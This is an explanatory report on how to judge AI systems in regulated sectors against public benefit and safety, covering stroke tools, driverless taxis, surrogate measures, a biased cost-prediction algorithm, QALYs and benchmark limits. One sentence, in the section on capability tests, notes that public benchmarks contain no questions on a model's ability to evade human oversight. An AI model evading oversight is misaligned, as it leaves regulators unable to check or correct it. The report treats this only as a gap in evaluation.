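# Evaluating AI systems against public benefit and safety in regulated sectors

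## What evaluation has to show in a safety-critical regulated sector

A sector is safety-critical when a failure in it can injure or kill people, including people who never chose to run the risk. Patients rarely choose the software their hospital uses to read their scans, and cyclists can't choose which cars share the road. Medicine, road transport, aviation and nuclear power are all safety-critical, and all four are regulated, meaning that a public body can refuse a product, restrict its use or take it out of service. British hospitals already use AI systems to spot strokes and skin cancers, and driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities. Evaluating such a system means finding out whether it gives the public what the sector's rules are meant to secure, at a risk the public can accept.

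Regulators can act at different stages. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a government minister decides whether to authorise a vehicle for driverless use. The minister can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement, for instance if the vehicle breaks a traffic law or can no longer drive safely and legally everywhere the authorisation covers. Suspicion alone is enough for a temporary suspension while the minister investigates. These parts of the Act were not yet in force in June 2026. In the United States, more of the oversight happens after sale. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviews complaints, investigates and oversees recalls. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has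 powers over licensed sites that range from giving advice to starting court proceedings, according to ONR's *Enforcement*.

### What the regulators are for

A public-interest objective is a benefit that a sector's rules or institutions exist to secure for the public, such as fewer deaths, better health or fair access to care. Regulators and legislatures write these objectives down, and the wording affects what an evaluation has to show.

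In medicine, an evaluation needs evidence of benefit as well as safety. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, bases its work on judging that "the benefits justify any risks", according to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). A tool that helps nobody fails this test even if it is nearly harmless, because it has no benefit to justify its small risk.

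Road regulators focus mostly on crashes. The US Code's *Purpose and policy* gives the aim of American vehicle safety law as reducing traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause, and NHTSA adds the economic costs of crashes to its own mission. The British Act aims for driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with them than without them. If driverless taxis drove as well as careful and competent people but drew passengers off buses and put more cars on the road, each taxi would meet the first aim, but the country might still miss the second. Test drives could not reveal this because the second aim concerns the whole road network.

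Aviation law in the US and the European Union puts safety ahead of its other objectives. The US Code's *General requirements* direct the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to work in the way that "best tends to reduce or eliminate the possibility or recurrence of accidents". They allow exemptions from the safety rules only where the FAA finds an exemption to be in the public interest. The US Code's *Air Commerce and Safety* defines that interest to include safety and security, as the highest priorities, and the encouragement of new aviation technology. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) similarly makes a high and uniform level of safety its principal objective and includes the industry's competitiveness among several further aims. Judging by these texts, an AI system that made flying cheaper but slightly more dangerous would be hard to approve.

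For nuclear power, ONR's *Our role* gives the regulator's mission as "to protect society by securing safe nuclear operations". Its American counterpart, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recently made a contentious change to its own mission statement. The NRC used to describe its task as providing "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which called for a mission statement under which licensing "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power's benefits to society (Exchange Monitor, 2024). The statement that the NRC (2025) adopted still opens with protecting public health and safety, but the agency is now to do this by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment".

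Before the Senate vote, Lyman (2024) objected in *"ADVANCE Act" Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety* that the law would erase 50 years of independent safety oversight. Lyman directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The commission's chairman, David Wright, said the new wording stays true to the principles of the Atomic Energy Act. Licensing decisions might settle that dispute, which a mission statement can't do. But the new text does widen the question, because keeping a useful and safe technology out of service now counts more plainly as a loss to the public.

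### Two running examples

The first example is an AI tool that advises clinicians, such as software that examines a brain scan and warns an emergency doctor of a possible stroke. The doctor decides what to do. Patients benefit if the warning brings the right treatment sooner, and the hospital benefits if its doctors save time. The patient bears nearly all of the physical risk, including a missed stroke and needless treatment after a false alarm. The doctor can overrule the tool in a single case, the hospital can switch it off, and the MHRA can act against the product. Patients care about the doctor's power to overrule it. Henrietta Hughes, deputy chair of the independent commission whose report the UK government announced in September 2026, said patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians". The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and also recommended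 stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

The second example is a driverless taxi. Its passengers get a ride, its operator gets the fare, and everyone on the road gains if it crashes less often than the drivers it replaces. The risk falls on the passengers, who chose to get in, and on pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who made no such choice.

How to stop the taxi is less obvious, because nobody sits at the wheel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's technical rules for fully automated vehicles, provides for a "remote intervention operator". Where the design includes one, this person can tell the driving system to bring the car to a safe stop, or can deactivate the system if it is safe to do so, but may not drive the car remotely. The regulator can also halt a whole fleet. The taxi still has to handle most of its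 mistakes itself, in seconds or less. A doctor, by contrast, may catch the clinical tool's mistake before it reaches the patient, so an evaluator of that tool has to study the doctor and the tool together.

### Whose interest counts

The public is one of several parties with a stake in either system. The developer wants approval quickly and at an affordable cost. The buyer, which may be a hospital or a taxi company, wants a product that works reliably and earns back its price. An individual user wants a good result this time, so a passenger late for a train might prefer a taxi that pushes through a crowded crossing. The public's interest covers everyone the system affects, including the people on the crossing.

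These parties also know different things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party can see when companies publish test scores for AI models. Developers see their own internal test results and user data. Regulators can't directly observe a model's abilities or its customers' satisfaction, so they rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and news coverage. Outside evaluators may have a conflict of interest if the companies they evaluate also pay them. The paper covers general AI models, and its main results come from a simulation, but the same imbalance arises when a taxi company holds all the records of its own fleet.

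The British debate over driverless vehicles shows how these interests conflict. British law requires the government to publish the safety principles it will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft for consultation. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured holding the vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful human driver, and 39% opposed it. Several objectors wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one. When the government asked again in 2025, some respondents said the standard was too low given the vehicles' abilities. Others warned that a higher one would burden developers and delay the vehicles' arrival, and companies added that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured.

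The government's draft keeps to the standard of the careful and competent driver, on the grounds that a stricter rule would go beyond international requirements, slow authorisation and so postpone the safety benefits. That argument suits developers, but if driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers, delay would also mean more injuries. This depends on the safety claim being true, and the evidence the UK government cites for it comes from a single American operator, Waymo, partly from the company's own research. The government warns in its consultation that other companies' vehicles, or future ones in Britain, may perform differently. "Deciding how safe and how beneficial is enough" covers how strict the standard should be.

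The interests of different groups within the public can also conflict. The European Commission defines an "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under a literal reading, the overall risk could fall while the risk to one group rose, for example if passengers became much safer and cyclists slightly less safe. PACTS (2024), a British transport safety council, argued in a briefing on the Act that driverless vehicles should improve safety for all road users, especially the most vulnerable, and noted that the government planned a fairness principle to that end. Evaluators have to count injuries separately for each group to know whether such a principle holds.

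### The basic terms

Safety engineers and regulators use a small vocabulary for all this, and some of the words have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A condition or event that could lead to harm | Low sun dazzles the taxi's cameras as a pedestrian steps out |
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to things they value | The taxi hits the pedestrian and breaks her leg |
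| Risk | The likelihood of a harm, taken together with its severity | The serious pedestrian injuries to expect in a million miles |
| Intended use | The purpose, users and setting for which a regulator assesses and approves a system | Helping emergency doctors look for strokes on adults' brain scans |
| Operating conditions | The places, weather, equipment or patients within which a system should work | The streets of one city, by day or night, but not in snow |
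| Verification | Checking that a system meets its written specification | Engineers confirm that the tool reports on every test scan within a minute |
| Validation | Checking that a system does the job people need, in the setting where they will use it | A hospital finds that stroke patients get the right treatment sooner |
| Assurance | The work of producing and checking grounds for confidence that a system meets stated requirements | An auditor goes through the taxi company's test records and reports to the regulator |

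A claim of safety has no definite meaning unless it specifies the operating conditions, which road regulators call a vehicle's operational design domain. Under the British Act, a vehicle can satisfy the self-driving test in some locations and circumstances and fail it in others, and each authorisation has to name the ones it covers. A claim of safety also has to specify the intended use, because the same stroke tool may work well on adults and be useless on children. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) similarly argues that many of AI's risks depend on how a specific system functions where people apply it, and not on the "capabilities" of the underlying model.

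A system can be hazardous even when nothing in it has broken. The European Commission separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions such as a dead sensor, from operational safety, which concerns systems that run as built but aren't good enough for the situation. Operational safety covers software that overlooks a pedestrian in fog even though the sensor works, as well as accidents that result from foreseeable misuse by a passenger. It deserves particular attention for AI systems because a system that has learned from examples can give a wrong answer in a case unlike any of them, even when every component works.

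Verification and validation are easy to confuse, but a system can pass one and fail the other. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's guide *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists formal verification as one assurance technique, in which engineers use mathematical methods, often proofs, to establish whether a system satisfies a specific requirement. Suppose they prove that the taxi's software never commands a speed above 30 miles an hour. That would verify the software against the speed requirement, but whether 30 is a sensible speed outside a school at half past three is a question of validation. The guide describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Communication matters because the people who decide on approval seldom ran the tests.

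### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a measure that reflects the public-interest objective, such as serious injuries per million miles for the taxi or disability after a stroke for the clinical tool. The next step is to decide how good the result has to be, and compared with what. The developer or independent researchers then gather evidence, from laboratory tests and simulation through to clinical trials or miles on public roads. Because results alone don't establish that a system is safe enough for its intended use, somebody has to write an argument that connects them to that claim, often in the form of a safety case. People who didn't build the system check the evidence and the argument. After approval, monitoring shows whether the system performs in daily use as expected from the evidence, and unexpectedly poor results can mean returning to an earlier step.

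In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted international rules for driverless vehicles that contain most of this sequence. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need audited safety management and credible test methods. They must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, and they must keep monitoring and reporting once it is on the road.

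The steps needn't run strictly in order. The commission on AI in British health care recommended staged authorisation, which the UK government compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed well. Part of the evidence for fuller approval would then come from real patients, after the regulator had given partial approval.

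## Turning a public objective into a measure

Evaluators have to turn a public objective, such as reducing death and disability from stroke, into a number before they can check whether an AI system serves it. This takes several decisions, any of which can make the same system look better or worse.

### From objective to number

For the stroke-warning tool, a reduction in death and disability would show in how patients are living some months later. Stroke researchers commonly record this about three months after the stroke, using the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A count or scale of what happens to people, such as this one, is called an outcome measure.

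The evaluator then has to choose what to observe. Phoning every patient after three months is slow and expensive, and some won't answer. The evaluator might instead use the minutes from arrival to treatment, which the hospital's computers already record. This would be a surrogate measure, something easier to observe that stands in for the outcome.

The next part of the measure is exposure, the amount of use over which the evaluator counts benefits and harms. For the stroke tool, that should be every adult who arrives with a suspected stroke. If the evaluator counted only the patients the tool flagged, the results would leave out the strokes it missed. The unit of exposure can also change how systems compare. Aircraft accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so an airline that flies short routes looks more dangerous per hour than a long-haul airline, even if the two are equally safe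 per flight.

The comparator is what the evaluator judges the system against. A tool that does worse than a stroke specialist may still do better than a tired junior doctor, who may be the only person available to read the scan at three in the morning. Follow-up has to last long enough for harm to appear. Three months is long enough to measure disability after a stroke, but a cancer that a screening programme missed may take a year or two to become apparent.

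Finally, evaluators should decide, before they see the results, which groups' outcomes to report separately, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that did badly by chance.

The measure for the stroke tool might be the share of adults with a suspected stroke who are dead or dependent on others three months later. Evaluators would compare that share between hospitals with the tool and similar hospitals without it, overall and by age, sex and ethnic group.

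The table gives typical choices for five sectors, including emergency dispatch, where AI software can monitor calls and alert the call handler to a likely cardiac arrest.

| Sector | Benefit measure | Safety measure | Exposure | Common surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health care | Patients alive and independent after treatment | Patients harmed by a missed diagnosis or needless treatment | Patients assessed | Cancers or strokes detected |
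| Roads | Trips made by people who can't drive themselves | Deaths and serious injuries | Miles driven | Hard braking and near misses |
| Aviation | Passengers who arrive on time | Fatal accidents | Flights or flight hours | Aircraft passing closer than the rules allow |
| Nuclear power | Electricity supplied | Radiation doses to workers and the public | Years of reactor operation | Unplanned shutdowns |
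| Emergency dispatch | Survival after cardiac arrest | Life-threatening calls given too low a priority | Emergency calls | Minutes until the first vehicle arrives |

Benefit and safety need separate scores because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a nuclear reactor that never runs is very safe but supplies no electricity.

### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

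Some outcomes take a decade to appear, and others are so rare that measuring their rate accurately would require data on millions of patients or miles driven. Evaluators can't avoid using surrogate measures, so they need to know when a surrogate reliably predicts the outcome.

A well-known warning about indirect measures comes from medicine. Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Although the irregular beats predicted death, suppressing them didn't prevent it, and the drugs had other, lethal effects that a count of irregular beats didn't capture.

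A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome is not enough evidence to rely on the surrogate. Better evidence comes from earlier trials that measured both and found that treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome by a predictable amount. The new system also has to work in the same way as those treatments. In stroke, faster treatment is a reasonable surrogate because clot-dissolving drugs work better the sooner a patient gets them. But if an AI tool saved time by making doctors less careful about whom they treated, treatment times would improve just as much, while some people without a stroke would receive a drug that can cause bleeding.

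Medical AI trials rely heavily on surrogate outcomes. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre, which are the least likely to become dangerous. Neither this trial nor a second one with 1,058 patients measured bowel cancer or deaths. Finding more adenomas probably prevents some cancers, but how many is unknown, so a 14-point rise in detection can't be treated as an equal improvement in patients' health.

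A surrogate can also stop tracking the outcome because people start trying to improve the surrogate itself. An ambulance service that has to report how soon the first vehicle arrives can improve its figure by sending a motorcycle, which can't carry the patient to hospital. A surrogate can also track the outcome well on average but badly for some of the people affected, as happened with an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

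### The algorithm that used spending in place of need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to identify the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were being applied to about 200 million people a year at the time.

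The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year. Cost was its label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The developers chose it with care. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is a "very efficient" summary of how much care a person needs. Sicker people generally cost more, and the claims data already included the figures. The developers also left race out of the inputs.

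The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia were also worse.

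The algorithm was close to fair as a predictor of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and child care, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and lower trust in the health system. When patients didn't receive care they needed, their costs were lower, and the algorithm treated those lower costs as a sign of better health.

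To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients of both races were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. Each did reasonably well at predicting all three outcomes, but they chose different people:

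| What the model predicted | Share of all costs among its top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions among its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An evaluator who looked only at predictive performance would have seen three similar models. The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias, and human review does little for people the algorithm never puts forward. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness at each score.

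The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### What has changed since 2019

Researchers now have better ways to detect a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels on a small sample before anyone builds the full model. On the health-spending problem, it needed 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity check would have passed the cost label, because cost is reliable, well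 measured and good at predicting the use of care. To detect the problem, a check would have to compare the label with patients' need for care, separately for groups with unequal access to it.

A US federal rule (Federal Register, 2024) forbids hospitals and other organisations that take federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires them to keep looking for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability. The spending algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. But race wasn't an input, and the fault was in what the model predicted, so a hospital that studied only the inputs could easily have missed the fault.

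In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections for race, age and disability after a court struck down the provisions on gender identity. The following month HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, a separate law that bars racial discrimination in programmes the department funds. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, says the removed provisions had covered discriminatory effects as well as purposes. Nobody has suggested that the spending algorithm's makers meant to disadvantage Black patients, so a similar case would now be hard to pursue under Title VI.

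Spending is still a common target. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that an AI model tested on more than 61,000 members of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had identified 41% of the costliest patients, compared with 29% for a traditional model. The commentary *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* (2025) argues against choosing patients by past spending, but mostly because it fails to save money. Among 13.1 million Medicaid patients, spending on the high-cost group fell by 41.6% in 2019, while spending on a larger "rising-risk" group nearly doubled. Because patients tend to cost less in the year after an exceptionally expensive one, past spending can be a poor guide even to future spending, let alone to need.

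### Putting benefit and harm on one scale

A good outcome measure still leaves the evaluator with two lists, one of people helped and one of people harmed. Suppose a tool warns that a patient may have a serious disease, and the doctor treats everyone it flags. A true positive is a flagged patient who has the disease, and a false positive is a flagged patient who doesn't. Net benefit combines the two:

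net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

- TP is the number of true positives.
- FP is the number of false positives.
- n is the number of patients assessed, whether or not the tool flagged them.
- p is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which treatment seems worthwhile.

The last term, p/(1 − p), weighs the harm of a needless treatment against the benefit of a necessary one. A doctor who would treat at a 10% chance of disease, but no lower, is willing to treat nine healthy people to treat one sick person. That doctor regards the harm of one needless treatment as a ninth of the benefit of one necessary treatment, which is the value of p/(1 − p) when p is 0.1.

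Now compare two tools on the same 1,000 patients, with p at 10%:

| Tool | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 180 | 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.060 |
| B | 70 | 45 | 0.070 − 0.045/9 = 0.065 |

Tool B is better although it finds ten fewer cases, because it spares 135 healthy people needless treatment, which at this threshold is worth as much as finding 15 cases. The difference of 0.005 is equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms.

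Which tool scores higher depends on the threshold, p. If both tools give fixed yes-or-no warnings, A scores higher than B when p is below about 7%. A threshold that low would suit a disease so dangerous, or a treatment so mild, that doctors would be willing to treat 15 or 20 healthy people to reach one sick one. Choosing p is a judgement about what matters to patients, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can often determine which tool scores higher. Evaluators therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of plausible thresholds, alongside the results of treating everybody and treating nobody. If 100 of these 1,000 patients had the disease, treating everybody would score 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0 at a 10% threshold, the same as treating nobody, and both tools would be worth having.

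Like detection rates, net benefit treats every case found as helping the patient by the same amount. If half of the cases a tool finds are mild ones that would never have caused trouble, the formula still counts them in full.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists measure benefit to patients in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health has a weight below 1, death has a weight of 0, and some scales give negative weights to states that people consider worse than death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal seven QALYs. The weights usually come from surveys in which members of the public say, for instance, how many years of life they would give up to avoid a particular disability.

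If the stroke tool saves ten patients from a disability that would have lowered their quality-of-life weight by 0.3 for ten years, the gain is 30 QALYs. If one of its false alarms also leads to a fatal bleed in someone who would otherwise have lived 12 years at a weight of 0.8, the loss is 9.6 QALYs, which leaves a net gain of 20.4. A health service can compare that figure with the QALYs it would gain by spending the same money on hip replacements or vaccines. It could not make that comparison using detection rates or deaths alone.

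Disability groups object that QALYs assign less value to extending the lives of people who are already disabled. If a patient's health is weighted at 0.6, saving her life for ten years earns six QALYs, while saving a person in full health for the same time earns ten. The tool would therefore score higher for saving the second patient. People with disabilities also tend to rate their own lives higher than the public rates them in the surveys. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act bars Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

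Age raises a similar difficulty, since an 80-year-old has fewer years to gain than a 30-year-old. A total also doesn't reflect how the gains are distributed. A thousand people who each gain nine hours of full health add up to about one QALY, the same as one person who gains a year.

Defenders reply that a health service with a fixed budget makes these trade-offs anyway, and that a published scale at least lets people dispute them. That's a fair reason to have some common scale, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about disability, which follows directly from multiplying years by quality. One way to fix this is to count every added year of life as a full year, whoever lives it, and use quality weights only for improvements in health. An evaluator can also report the deaths, disabilities and injuries beside the QALY total, so that readers who reject the weights can still use the results.

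### Benefits that safety measures miss

An injury count doesn't include benefits such as a driverless taxi taking a blind passenger to work, or a patient getting a scan result in two days instead of the previous three weeks. These benefits need separate measures, which have their own pitfalls.

Software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue shortens the wait for the patients it flags and lengthens it for everyone else, including patients whose urgent scans the software missed. The average wait might not change, so an evaluator has to look at the longest waits and at the waits of patients who turned out to be seriously ill.

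Saved staff time is easy to measure, but its benefit to the public depends on how the hospital uses it. In a Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Patients benefit if the radiologists spend the saved hours on biopsies or difficult cases, but the hospital could instead employ fewer radiologists to save money. A study that presents saved time as a public benefit should therefore track how the hospital used the hours.

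Cost belongs on the list because public money spent on one system isn't available for another. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI agents for public bodies should report at least cost and fairness alongside task success. It notes that running costs can differ by orders of magnitude between agents.

Access is the benefit most likely to be uneven. Young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities consulted by Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare described exclusion as a risk to patients' safety. Carers feared a two-tier system and wanted other routes into care for people who can't easily use digital ones. If a hospital measures its AI booking service only by how quickly users get an appointment, the figures will leave out people who gave up before booking one.

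### Groups that the average hides

Suppose a diagnostic tool is used on 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Before the tool, doctors misdiagnosed 10% of patients in each group. With it, the error rate falls to 7% for the majority but rises to 15% for the minority. The tool succeeds on an overall measure, because total errors drop from 100 to 78, even though minority patients are now 50% more likely to be misdiagnosed.

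A measure can work less well for some groups without anyone noticing. SCORE2, a score that European doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, was calibrated to the average risk in each of four regions of Europe. Dutch studies cited in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* found that it performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

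Sometimes the error comes from the measuring instrument. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* explains that pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, vary in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin. If a study used those readings both to train a model and to check it, the model could reproduce the instrument's error and still appear to perform equally well for every group.

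The Faculty of Public Health, a British professional body, wants the MHRA to require results by subgroup, including whether predicted risks match actual ones in each. This is difficult when subgroups are small. In the example above, 15 errors among 100 minority patients are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 23%, so performance may not have worsened at all. To get a clearer answer, researchers have to recruit more people from small groups than those groups' share of the population. Otherwise "no significant difference between groups" may only mean that the study was too small to find one.

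### What members of the public asked for

Someone has to decide which of these measures comes first, and ordinary surveys don't help much. The Health Foundation, a British charity, surveyed 8,000 people in the UK for *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), and 55% said that technology improves the quality of care, but an evaluator can't work out from that figure what to measure. The foundation also worked with the polling company Ipsos to question a smaller group in more depth, and Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) report the findings in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*.

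The 78 participants met in workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. They heard from experts, worked through real uses of AI and discussed how to trade accuracy, speed and fairness against each other. They put accuracy first, and valued speed as a way to cut waiting lists only once accuracy and human oversight were assured. Ipsos reports in *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* that they generally wanted a tool to match or beat the clinician who would otherwise do the job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". If the "enough time" is the clinician's, this is a demanding comparator, because many patients now see a hurried clinician.

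Seventy-eight people can't represent a whole country, though they had more information and more time than survey respondents get. Their answer also has to be translated into a measure, and the simplest one, the percentage of correct answers, is a bad choice. If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, a tool that never gave a warning would be right 90% of the time, while Tool A from the earlier example, which finds 80 of the 100, would be right only 80% of the time. Percent correct gives the same weight to a missed stroke and a false alarm, which is probably not what anyone in Cardiff or York meant. The 117 health professionals from 31 organisations who spoke to the commission were strongly sceptical of evidence based only on accuracy scores in controlled settings, and wanted to see how tools perform with real and varied patients.

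Participants also agreed on a principle that AI "should not result in worse care for any group", as the UK government summarises it. This could mean that no group should get worse care than it had before, or that no group should get worse care than the others. The spending algorithm might have passed the first test, because it steered extra help towards patients of both races, but it failed the second badly, because Black patients had to be sicker to receive that help. To check both, an evaluator has to report how each group's care changed and the size of the gap between groups before and after.

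## How these measures differ from general capability tests

Most published scores for AI models come from capability tests, which measure what a model can do on set tasks, apart from any particular use. These tests are usually benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand questions from medical licensing exams. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability tests from impact evaluations, which treat the system's help as an intervention and measure its effect, usually with human participants. Judging a system against a public-interest objective calls for an impact evaluation.

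| | Capability test | Evaluation against a public objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object of the test | A model on its own | The model together with its users and their workplace |
| Tasks | Set questions or cases, usually complete and clearly written | Whatever cases turn up, with details missing |
| Score | Share of correct answers, or marks from a grader | What happens to people |
| Comparator | Other models, sometimes human experts | The care or driving that people get now |
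| Rare severe errors | Usually count as much as any other wrong answer | Need a count of their own |
| What a pass permits | A claim that the model can do tasks like these | Use for a stated purpose, under stated conditions |

Some newer tests fall between the two columns. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that a clinician version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks that OpenAI released in April 2026, while answers written by doctors scored 43.7. The doctors had unlimited time and internet access, which makes this a demanding comparison. But the test compares written answers, and a hospital needs to know how its patients would fare with and without the tool. The score also doesn't measure how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use, because about a third of the examples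 come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included extra hard cases.

A good score on a general capability test doesn't amount to regulatory approval. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to assess. Of the questions relevant to those risks, 61.6% on average concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned a model's ability to evade human oversight. The paper concludes that public benchmarks are insufficient, on their own, as evidence of compliance. The code covers general-purpose models, not medical devices, but device regulators have a similar problem because they approve a product for an intended use, which an exam score doesn't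 specify.

### From the model to the person using it

A model that answers well when a researcher types in the whole case may do much worse when a patient describes it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., Nature Medicine, 2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant worked through one or two of ten written scenarios, which included gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. They had to choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Three groups could consult a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

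When the researchers gave the models the full text, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, but significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

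The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information. Second, people failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions people finally listed were correct only 38.7% of the time. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

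Bean and colleagues tried two tests without human participants, and neither reliably predicted how people would do with the models. They first scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model got over 80% where its users got under 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The scenarios in which they did well also had no relation to the ones in which people did well, so an evaluator couldn't correct the simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

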